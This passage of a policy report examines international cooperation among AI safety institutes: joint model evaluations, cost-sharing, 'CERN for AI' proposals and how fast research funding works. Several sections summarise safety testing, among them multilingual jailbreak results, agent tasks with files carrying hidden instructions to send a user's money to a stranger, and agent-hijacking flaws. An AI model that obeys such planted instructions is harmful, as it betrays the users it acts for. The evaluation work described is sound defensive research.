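The network's main written product so far is advice. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests. Around the time of a meeting in Seoul, the network then completed its first full guidance document, which is for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the document covers choosing tests, making results comparable,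 getting the best performance out of a model and keeping logs. In a companion piece, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should publish their aims and methods but may withhold cyber and weapons datasets. A similar compromise would let an allied institute interpret a classified result without seeing the test.

### Three joint exercises

All three exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods, so their scores say little about whether any model was safe to release.

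| Exercise | Models | What the model had to do | Who ran the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Respond safely in ten languages; solve cyber tasks | Singapore (languages), UK (cyber) |
| July 2025 | Unnamed models, some open and some closed | Act as an agent without leaking data or committing fraud; solve cyber tasks | Singapore (leaks and fraud); UK, EU and Australia (cyber) |

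**The pilot** used public tests that the institutes knew were too easy, because they wanted to see whether three teams would get the same answer. They did not, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* shows:

| Team | Maths accuracy | Reading score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 |
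| US | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap in maths scores to two causes. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways. After the fix, the scores were within two points of each other.

The reading scores differed because the American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. Both approaches are legitimate, since the first comes closer to what a determined user could get from the model and the second to what a casual user would get. But a minister who saw only the scores of 73 and 83 might think the teams had tested different models.

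**The second exercise** tested whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English. The institutes translated about 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and native speakers at the institutes checked the answers. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, but stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English results. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, a model sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

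The institutes also had another AI model grade the answers, and its grades differed from the human ones more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, compared with 15.0% in Telugu, so the problem was not confined to languages with little training data.

In the cyber part, Britain ran a public set of 40 hacking tasks and a French benchmark, and Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This time the teams agreed on their instructions to the model before they started. That sped up the later review, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

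The third exercise tested agents, which was much harder. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some were requests to do something harmful. Others were harmless requests that contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%.

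The low pass rate partly reflects incompetence as well as danger. An agent failed some harmless tasks if it couldn't use the tools, and in English about 30% of attempts at harmless tasks broke down. A more capable model could therefore score better without being any more careful. Each figure also comes from a single run.

The human graders disagreed about what counts as harm, such as whether it is unsafe for an agent to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, or whether unblocking a website is always a risk. Some graders gave such cases a pass or fail anyway, while others marked them as impossible to assess. The AI graders did worse than in the previous exercise, disagreeing with humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, and were usually more lenient.

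The cyber strand produced more practical advice. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open models, changing one setting at a time. The choice of test affected the success rate far more than the wording of the instructions or the removal of a single tool. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off, so an institute can halve its computing by stopping at five attempts instead of ten.

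One result was that the two models gained almost nothing from more than a million tokens per task, but stronger models in UK AISI's later tests improved greatly up to 50 million. An institute that still treated the 2025 finding as a rule would underestimate the risk. Shared guidance needs an expiry date, or at least a member responsible for rechecking it with new models.

### Who gains independent knowledge

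An institute that takes part in a joint exercise does not necessarily learn to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses published records to code each institute's role in three joint exercises. Singapore and Britain held leading roles and ran models in all three, while Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs. The US took no part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later published one.

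In the second exercise, Kenyan staff graded and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, so risks that matter in Kenya became part of an international test. But Singapore ran those tasks and set the scoring rules. Kiswahili, Telugu and Hindi were among the languages in which the AI graders were least reliable.

Adan and colleagues want every participant to lead at least one part of an exercise, have direct access to the model, and have the right to reuse the tools afterwards. This would cost more, because several institutes would need computing power and engineers for work that one could do alone. They acknowledge that they can't tell from the documents whether Canada and Kenya were denied a larger role or preferred a smaller one.

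Whether the present arrangement is good enough depends on why a government joined. A country that mainly wants to know how models behave in its language gets that information at very low cost. A country that wants to be able to check foreign models itself should ask to run some of the tests, even if Singapore could run them more cheaply.

### Tests between two countries

Two institutes can agree on more detail than ten. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work, with no attacker involved, so the subject is closer to AI safety than to AI security, but the method would suit both. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that the institutes agreed on 12 tasks and the agent's main features, then each built its own test environment to find out whether the environment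 affected the results.

None of the three agents the institutes tested was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks. Agents often finished the job but looked up data they didn't need or sent it to the wrong person. The institutes scored safety separately from success and left out safety checks that never became relevant. For example, an agent that failed to send an e-mail got no credit for keeping a password out of it. This scoring method avoids much of the confusion in the third network exercise.

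Britain and the United States have gone further in their access to models. In April 2024 they agreed to test models together and exchange staff. Later that year their institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The American team found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public cyber tasks, while the best earlier model it was compared with solved 35%.

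In 2025 both institutes also examined OpenAI's products, largely in parallel. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using, if combined with a way of hijacking the agent. The company said it fixed them within one business day. The British institute concentrated on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Dividing the work this way avoids duplication, but neither institute checks the other's results.

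The network's exercises have relied mostly on open models, which anyone can download. The bilateral tests covered unreleased and commercial models, probably in part because developers find it easier to trust two institutes with confidential information than ten. A government that wants early warning about new models may therefore learn more from one well-connected partner than from the whole network, though it will depend heavily on that partner.

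Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) comes closer to being a shared laboratory. The government announced it at a NATO cyber conference in London in November 2024, with £8.22 million of initial funding. It brings together the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre, the defence laboratory, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and Queen's University Belfast, and it was meant to attract money from industry. It studies AI security in the strict sense, including attacks on AI systems and hostile states' use of AI.

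The British government said that LASR would work with allies, starting with the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the US) and NATO. But Britain founded the laboratory and provided the first funding, so an ally that joins is taking part in a British-led programme. This arrangement is quick to set up and can use existing agreements for handling secrets. It suits allies that want to work on particular problems, but not those that want an equal say in choosing them.

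### What sharing saves

IFP estimated that an adequately funded American centre would need $24.6 million a year to develop evaluations and standards. If four institutes each spent that much on the same work, they would spend $98.4 million a year in total. A joint programme would cost $24.6 million a year, plus whatever each institute spent on coordination and on checking that the tests work in its own country.

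With *n* institutes, a programme cost of *D* and extra costs of *c* for each institute, sharing saves money when:

*D* + *n* × *c* < *n* × *D*

This simplifies to *c* < *D* × (*n* − 1)/*n*. For four institutes, *c* must be less than $18.45 million. If each institute kept ten people for coordination and local checks, at IFP's rate of about $350,000 per person, *c* would be $3.5 million, well below that limit. The total would be $38.6 million, a saving of nearly $60 million a year.

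The example assumes that all four need identical tests and that a joint programme costs no more than a national one. Neither is likely to be quite true:

| Assumption | Sharing saves money if extra costs per institute are below |
|---|---|
| All the work can be shared, at the cost of one programme | $18.5m |
| The shared programme costs 50% more than a national one | $15.4m |
| Half the work has to stay national, for example because it is secret | $9.2m |
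| All the work can be shared, but only two institutes take part | $12.3m |

A more serious problem is that most institutes don't have $24.6 million to save. The American, Canadian and Australian institutes together had about $27 million for all their work in 2026, even counting that year's half of CAISI's loan. A shared programme would give them tests they could not otherwise afford, so their governments should expect better evidence for their money rather than savings. The calculation also leaves out the cost of running the tests, which IFP budgets separately.

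If Britain, the US, Canada and Australia split the cost equally, each would pay $6.15 million, more than the Australian institute's yearly budget. If they paid in proportion to total government spending, as calculated earlier, the US would pay about $17.7 million, Britain $4.5 million, Australia $1.2 million and Canada $1.1 million. The American share would exceed CAISI's whole appropriation for 2026. Either the US would have to provide new money or Britain would have to pay more than its share, as it does now.

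Some duplication is worth paying for. In the pilot, Singapore's score was more than six points too low, and the error might have gone unnoticed if the other two teams had not run the same test. A second run is cheap when the test already exists. If it costs $500,000 and has a 5% chance of catching a mistake, it pays for itself when the mistake would have cost more than $10 million, which is plausible for a decision on whether banks or hospitals may use a model.

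Building a second test from scratch costs much more, but it makes sense when the design of the first test might be producing the result. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes wanted to find out whether this was happening. It would be sensible for the four to build most tests once, have a second institute rerun those that affect important decisions, and build two independent versions of only the few most important ones.

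### What a "CERN for AI" would do

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different projects. Researchers in Europe have called for one since at least 2018. Four later proposals show the range:

| Proposal | Mission | Members | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Building CERN for AI* (2025), from CFG | Build trustworthy general-purpose AI | European countries and close allies | Strict protection for the most capable models |
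| AI Safety Project, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) | Large-scale research on AI safety | Potentially many countries | Needs protected access to firms' models |
| Network of public laboratories, in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) | Develop defences against dangerous AI | Several democracies | Secret where publication would help an attacker |
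| MAGIC (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) | Be the only place in the world that builds the most advanced AI | As many countries as possible | Very high security |

CFG's plan is the only one of the four with a substantial budget, roughly €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, most of it for computing. That is a lot for a research laboratory, but €10 billion to €12 billion a year is less than Anthropic alone was on course to spend on computing and infrastructure in 2026. The European Commission's estimate for a European frontier model is in the hundreds of billions, which suggests that CFG's budget would be enough to start competing with frontier developers but not to keep up with them.

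The proposals mostly let the founding governments choose the site. Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, wants several laboratories in different countries so that no single government or accident can determine the outcome. MAGIC would instead concentrate the work in one institution while governments banned it everywhere else, so it would need the consent of the US and China to be effective.

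Only Bengio's network is mainly about defence, and even his laboratories would need very capable models of their own. Ho and colleagues propose safety research, some of which would overlap with security. CFG's laboratory and MAGIC would build models and do security research largely to protect them. CFG had earlier suggested that a science-focused laboratory could also take over the evaluation work that the EU's AI Office, as a regulator, is poorly suited to do.

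The European Commission has also used the comparison with CERN, but for projects that have little to do with security. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, cited CERN as the model for a €20 billion plan for very large AI computing centres. That November the Commission launched RAISE, a €107 million pilot that supports the use of AI in science. A finance ministry asked to fund a "CERN for AI" should therefore ask which kind of project is meant.

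### CERN, ITER and EuroHPC as precedents

CERN is the successful case that advocates have in mind. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, and EuroHPC is a European partnership that buys supercomputers. They divide costs in different ways:

| | CERN | ITER | EuroHPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost shares | In proportion to national income | EU about 45%, six other members about 9% each | EU pays up to half of a top machine, the host country and its partners the rest |
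| What members get back | Contracts, with some preference for countries that have received few | Work for their own industries, which make most of the parts | Computing time in proportion to what they paid |
| Time to first results | Eight years from first proposal to first accelerator | First operation planned for 2016, now 2034 | About three years from founding to first machines |

CERN's shares are simple and fair, and its preference for under-represented countries is mild. On supply contracts, a firm from such a country can match the lowest bid if its own was within 20% of it. The rule would help less in AI, where most of the money would go on chips that hardly any member produces. European governments would still be paying American and Taiwanese companies.

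ITER shows what can go wrong when every member wants industrial work. Members contribute mainly by making components at home, which then have to fit together to within millimetres. Engineers found mismatched sections of the reactor vessel and cracked cooling pipes, and the repairs contributed to years of delay. The 2024 schedule added about €5 billion to the cost. Choosing the site was also slow because France and Japan both wanted it. Japan gave way in 2005 in return for extra staff posts, contracts and a research programme of its own.

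An AI security laboratory could have a similar problem if one country wrote the test tasks, another the scoring software and a third the agent. Even a detail as small as the limit on answer length caused trouble in the institutes' pilot. Giving each partner a complete test to build would be safer.

EuroHPC is the most useful model for computing because each side's return is easy to measure. JUPITER, its largest machine, opened just over three years after a German site was chosen in 2022. But EuroHPC supplies computers and leaves most of the research to its users, so it could support a joint security programme without directing it.

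Another difficulty is that CERN's founding treaty requires the organisation to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to publish its results or make them generally available. These rules helped scientists from hostile countries work together during the Cold War, but a laboratory that studied working cyberattacks, or protected model weights from foreign intelligence services, could not follow them.

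### Objections to a shared laboratory

Critics mostly worry that a laboratory would arrive too late. Physicists could wait eight years for an accelerator because nobody else was going to build it, whereas AI firms release new models every few months. Supporters reply that the founders need not wait for a treaty. CERN worked through a provisional council from 1952, two years before its convention took effect, and governments could start an AI laboratory inside an existing body such as EuroHPC. That would probably shorten the legal process by several years. The laboratory would still not be competitive at building frontier models, because firms would keep improving theirs. Falling behind firms is less of a problem for research on how to test and defend models, as long as the laboratory can change topics quickly.

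The host state could also take control in a crisis. In June 2026 an American order cut off foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models overnight, and a host government might similarly cut them off from a laboratory on its territory. A treaty can protect the premises from the host's police and courts, as CERN's agreements do, and partners can keep copies of data and software in several countries. These protections are good enough for published research but weaker for a laboratory with powerful models, because the host still supplies the electricity and the country that makes the chips can restrict exports.

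Holding such models would also make the laboratory an attractive target for theft. Advocates argue that one well-defended site is easier to protect than many companies. That is true if the companies stop holding similar models, as they would under MAGIC. Under the other plans, the laboratory would be one more place to attack, with staff from many countries to vet. Protection against the most capable states depends on help from national security agencies, and much of that help would come from the host country, giving it still more control.

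Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a large public laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the firms whose models most need their attention. It would also have to compete with the salaries those firms pay. CERN avoids a similar problem by employing relatively few of its scientists. It has fewer than 3,000 staff but more than 12,000 visiting researchers, most of them paid by their home universities. An AI security laboratory could likewise host researchers from universities and national institutes, though it would still need a permanent core of well-paid engineers.

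These objections are much stronger against a laboratory that builds frontier models than against one that studies how to secure them. A security laboratory with 200 researchers at $500,000 each would spend $100 million a year on staff. Spending the same amount on computing would bring the total to $200 million, about a fiftieth of CFG's plan. The laboratory could publish most of its work and leave attack techniques and infrastructure data to national agencies. It could also begin as a joint programme of a few institutes that already test models together, and get its own building only if the work outgrew them.

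Such a laboratory would still depend on AI firms because, without a frontier model of its own, it would have to ask developers for access. Ho and colleagues warn that firms may refuse for security or commercial reasons. The founding governments should therefore negotiate access before they choose a site. If several large developers won't let an international team test their models, the money would be better spent on national institutes that already have access.

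## Judging whether joint projects make research faster and more relevant

Nobody has measured whether joint projects make AI security research faster on balance. But studies from other fields cover many of the steps involved, and the speed of AI progress shows how much a delay matters.

Pace here means the time from someone posing a question to researchers delivering a usable result. This includes any time a firm spends reviewing a finished test before publication, because the result isn't usable yet. A result is relevant if it still applies to current models and changes a decision, such as whether to take a hospital's old software offline. Fast research can still be irrelevant if a team tests last year's model or answers a question that no official was asking.

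### How far models advance while a funder decides

The cyber task horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, helps to put numbers on delay. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of:

2^(*t*/*d*)

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a November 2025 estimate of 8 months for *d* and a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months. The last column below uses 2.9 months, as implied by AISI's later tests with more tokens per task.

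| Delay | Growth if *d* = 8 | Growth if *d* = 4.7 | Growth if *d* = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 3.3 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 18 times |

A representative of an American philanthropy told the Paris Peace Forum that its "best case" from call to payment was five months. The philanthropy's main bottlenecks were board approval and the payment process, especially for foreign organisations. The UK government announced the Alignment Project's first grants on 20 February 2026, roughly seven months after the project's launch.

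Suppose the best model has a horizon of two hours when a funder opens a call. If the best model's horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it would be about 4.2 hours after five months, 5.6 hours after seven and nearly 12 hours after a year.

A one-year project that follows a seven-month award process ends 19 months after the call opened, by which time the horizon has grown about 16-fold. Cutting the award process to one month would reduce that growth to about 7-fold. Even then, the team would need to repeat its main tests on the models available when the project ends, and the grant should include money for that.

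The calculation shows how quickly a measurement becomes outdated as new models appear, but it is weak evidence of how much harm those models would do. AISI's tasks are self-contained and cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs, so a horizon 16 times as long does not make a model 16 times as dangerous.

### How much to trust the doubling times

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* included the eight-month estimate in December 2025, but by February AISI had an internal estimate of 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model moves the newer figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which implies growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and it had published no newer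 doubling time by late November 2026.

A separate study by Lyptus Research, involving ten professional security experts, produced a similar figure. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, which means it grows by a factor of about 4.3 each year. Lyptus measured the horizon at a 50% success rate and AISI at 80%, so their horizons in hours are not comparable, but their doubling times can be roughly compared.

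All these estimates are least certain for the newest models. Only six tasks in AISI's set take an expert eight hours or more. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. The difference between 4.7 and 5.7 months is therefore too uncertain for a funder to plan around. Even on the slowest estimate, the horizon nearly triples during a year's delay, which is enough to make many test results obsolete.

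### Which research goes out of date

A capability test can only rank new models while some of its tasks are too hard for the best one. If the hardest task takes a human expert *L* hours and the best model has a horizon of *H* hours, the test will last for roughly:

*d* × log₂(*L*/*H*) months

If AI models have a two-hour time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months, they would reach a 16-hour task in about 14 months. If the award process took seven months and building the test took another five, about two months would remain to use it.

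Sometimes a model beats a test even sooner. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company with secret commercial research. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in the first time AISI used the test, succeeding in all 12 attempts. AISI announced the result on 1 December and warned that there was "no evidence" that progress would slow down, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

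Zero Energy is still somewhat useful as a measurement. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every completed run, but took a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. Recording time and cost as well as success can therefore keep a test informative for one or two more models.

The result was also relevant because it reached people who could act on it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by advising organisations to fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days" and to disconnect old systems that nobody can patch or monitor, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. It also told them to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated. The NCSC's Peter Haigh acknowledged that only the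 urgency of these measures was new. It isn't yet known whether any company changed its plans in response.

The result needed to be treated with caution because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Publishing early with these flaws listed was probably better than fixing the router and rerunning the test first, as a slower project might have done. The Five Eyes cyber agencies had already warned in June that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

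Results from a closed model can stay useful after the model is no longer new. UK AISI found that the best open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, so a late result on a closed model may still provide early warning about open ones. The same gap is a problem for researchers who only have access to open models. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the best closed model's horizon would be 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the one they measure.

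Other research ages much more slowly. A sealed device that stops a spy from reading model weights protects a new model just as well as an old one, if the model fits on it. A mathematical limit on how much an attacker can learn from each of a model's answers holds as long as its assumptions do. Better AI could eventually defeat either protection by finding flaws in the hardware or attacks that the theory left out. Even so, a seven-month award process does little harm to a five-year hardware project. A joint fund could use a slow, careful process for such work and a much faster one for capability tests.

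### How well funders choose proposals

Funders spend much of the time before an award on peer review, but reviewers can disagree widely about an application's quality. Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found that two ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different applications.

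The Paris Peace Forum cites this study for its claim that agreement between reviewers is close to random. That is a little too strong as a general statement, because the NIH had eventually funded all 25 projects in the study. Reviewers may agree on which proposals are hopeless and disagree only about the good ones. If so, the Alignment Project's first cut, from 800 applications to 101, was probably more reliable than its second, from 101 to 60.

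Reviewers also seem to treat some kinds of proposal worse than others. A study by Bromham, Dinnage and Hua of 18,476 proposals to an Australian Research Council programme over five years found that interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to be funded. The disadvantage grew with the distance between the fields in a proposal, regardless of the main field, the number of collaborators or the type of university. However, the study could not rule out that those proposals were weaker.

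Shorter application forms may not save researchers time. Herbert and colleagues (2015) surveyed applicants to Australia's medical research council before and after it shortened its form, and the average time per application rose from 34 working days to 38. The increase may be due more to competition for grants than to the form.

A two-stage call saves more. If all 800 applicants to the Alignment Project had spent 38 days on a full proposal, they would have used about 138 years of working time. At an assumed £100,000 a year, that would cost £14 million, about half of the £27 million fund. If each applicant instead spent three days on a short form and only the 101 shortlisted teams spent 38 days on a full proposal, the cost would be about £2.8 million. The second stage takes extra time, but only for the shortlisted teams.

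### Lotteries and fast grants

Some funders draw lots among good proposals that reviewers cannot separate. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation began doing so in 2017 in a programme for risky projects, after an initial quality check. New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants. When Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants there, 63% of the 126 who replied found the lottery acceptable and 25% did not. The British Academy began a trial with small grants in 2022 and reported a more diverse group of award holders, although it compared them with those from earlier years instead of running both methods at the same time.

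None of this shows that lotteries lead to better research. They also save less time than one might expect, because reviewers still check every proposal and a lottery doesn't speed up a slow board or payments office. Their biggest advantage for a joint fund may be that they make it easier to evaluate, because drawing lots creates two groups of projects that are equally good on average, one with grants and one without.

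Fast Grants, a private programme for COVID-19 research, is the best-known attempt to fund research quickly. It started in April 2020, promised decisions within 48 hours, and made more than 260 grants totalling over $50 million. In the organisers' survey of recipients, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant sped up their work by a few months. Recipients had reason to answer favourably, and the organisers had no comparison group of rejected applicants.

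Governments would find it hard to match that speed. Fast Grants had money available and few people to consult, whereas the Alignment Project has about 15 backers, some with their own criteria. But the backers of a joint fund could agree to set aside a small share of the money, say 10%, and let a few experts spend it on urgent tests without asking every backer again. They would have to accept that some of these grants would go to weak projects.

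### Whether targeted calls change what researchers study

A joint fund usually invites proposals on a chosen topic, in the hope that more researchers will take it up. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), tested whether this happens, using grants from the Research Council of Norway and the Swiss National Science Foundation. The study covered everything the lead scientists published before, during and after a grant, including papers unrelated to the grant. *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, by Brady, Traag and colleagues, describes the method, which sorts publications into many narrow topics and compares those from before and after the award.

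Targeted grants did not clearly change scientists' topics more than ordinary grants did. Scientists in both groups changed topics gradually and by similar amounts. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant focused more on the grant's subject, so funders got research on the topic they paid for, but the scientists' other work changed much less.

The study covered only publications, so it would have missed effects on patents or contracts. The programmes it compared also had widely varying aims. Other fields offer little evidence to check its findings against. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* notes that there is little causal evidence on how funding affects the direction of research, and that most studies cover health.

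For AI security research, the finding matters most when a government wants a lasting group of experts. A single funding call may well produce a good set of cyber tests, but the researchers could return to their old subjects when the money runs out. Long-term posts or repeated calls seem more likely to keep them, though the study tested neither.

### What collaboration costs

Collaboration takes time that researchers could otherwise spend on research. Cummings and Kiesler (2007) studied 491 collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects that involved more universities coordinated their work less and reported fewer results, and the lack of coordination statistically explained the shortfall. This suggests that joint projects should fund coordination from the start rather than try to minimise it as an overhead.

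Studies of published papers give a more favourable picture. Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi (2008) examined 4.2 million papers from American universities and found that collaborations between universities produced the highest-impact papers when they included a top university. Papers with authors from more than one country also tend to be cited more. But Wagner, Whetsell and Mukherjee (2019) found that these papers combine existing knowledge in more conventional ways than other papers do, possibly because communicating across borders is harder.

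These findings conflict less than they seem to. Cummings and Kiesler started from funded projects, so their results include collaborations that produced very little, while studies of papers leave out collaborations that fell apart before publishing anything. Successful scientists also find foreign partners more easily, and would probably have written highly cited papers without them. A paper with authors in four countries may get more citations partly because more people know one of the authors. A government therefore can't use any of the citation studies to predict what would happen if it added another partner to a particular project.

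Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2019) addressed part of this selection problem by following scientists who applied to Sinergia, a Swiss programme for joint projects between research groups. Scientists published more after taking part in the competition, whether or not they won. Winning made them more likely to publish with their fellow applicants, but did not increase their individual output any further. An evaluation that compared winners with scientists who had never applied would have wrongly attributed the increase in publications to the grants.

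Citations are also a poor measure of what governments want from security research, because much of the most useful work may be classified or may be a warning to one agency. A simpler test is whether a partner saves the team more time than it takes up. Suppose a team needs five months to negotiate access to a model that a foreign institute is already testing. If the two can agree on a joint test in two months, the team gets its result three months sooner, provided that the developer lets the institute share access. If the partner has no model, data or specialists that the team lacks, working together can only slow the team down.

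### A checklist for existing projects

Six measures would show most of what a government needs to know about a joint project. The table applies them to the Alignment Project.

| Measure | What to record | The Alignment Project so far | Measurable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to award | Months from opening the call to the first payment | About seven months to the announcement; payment dates not public | Partly |
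| Time to model access | Days from a researcher's request to the first test | Offers computing and model credits; waiting times not public | No |
| Results on current models | Share of experiments that include a model less than six months old | A few early papers; no full list | No |
| Reuse | Tests, code or methods that another institute has used | No public record | No |
| Decisions changed | The decision, who made it and when | No public record | No |
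| Comparison group | What similar projects achieved without a grant | 41 shortlisted projects without a grant from the fund | Not yet, but possible |

The third measure should leave out theory and hardware, or a fund would score badly for supporting research that lasts. Six months is a fairly generous limit, since if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of about 2.4 in six.

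Influence on decisions is the hardest item to record honestly, because researchers like to claim it and officials may say they would have acted anyway. A funder could ask the agency that wants a result to write down beforehand what it plans to do and which finding would change that plan. If the agency can't name such a finding, the project may still be good science, but it is unlikely to be relevant in the sense used here.

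The 41 unfunded projects are a useful but imperfect comparison group, because any weak ones among them would make the grants look more effective than they were. Comparing only the projects just above and just below the cut-off would be fairer. Jacob and Lefgren (2011) did this for NIH grants and found that a grant led to about one extra publication in five years, an increase of 7%. Unsuccessful applicants often found money elsewhere.

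A study of 101 projects would be unlikely to detect an effect that small. With 60 projects in one group and 41 in the other, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 28 percentage points, such as 64% of funded projects and 36% of the others producing a method that another institute used. To find smaller effects, joint funds would have to pool their records over several rounds. Choosing among borderline proposals by lottery in those rounds would make the comparison more convincing.

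This comparison tests whether the grants helped, but not whether joint funding by several governments and firms helped. To test that, AISI could compare the Alignment Project with grants it makes alone, such as those from its Challenge Fund, on how quickly grants are awarded and how much the research is reused. The subjects and grant sizes differ, so only a large difference in results would be informative.

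A similar programme is unlikely in 2026, so UK AISI has time to collect the data before any second round. It must already know when it paid each team and when each team received its credits, so it could publish the first two measures now. A fair count of reuse and changed decisions will have to wait until the last of the two-year projects finishes, around early 2028.
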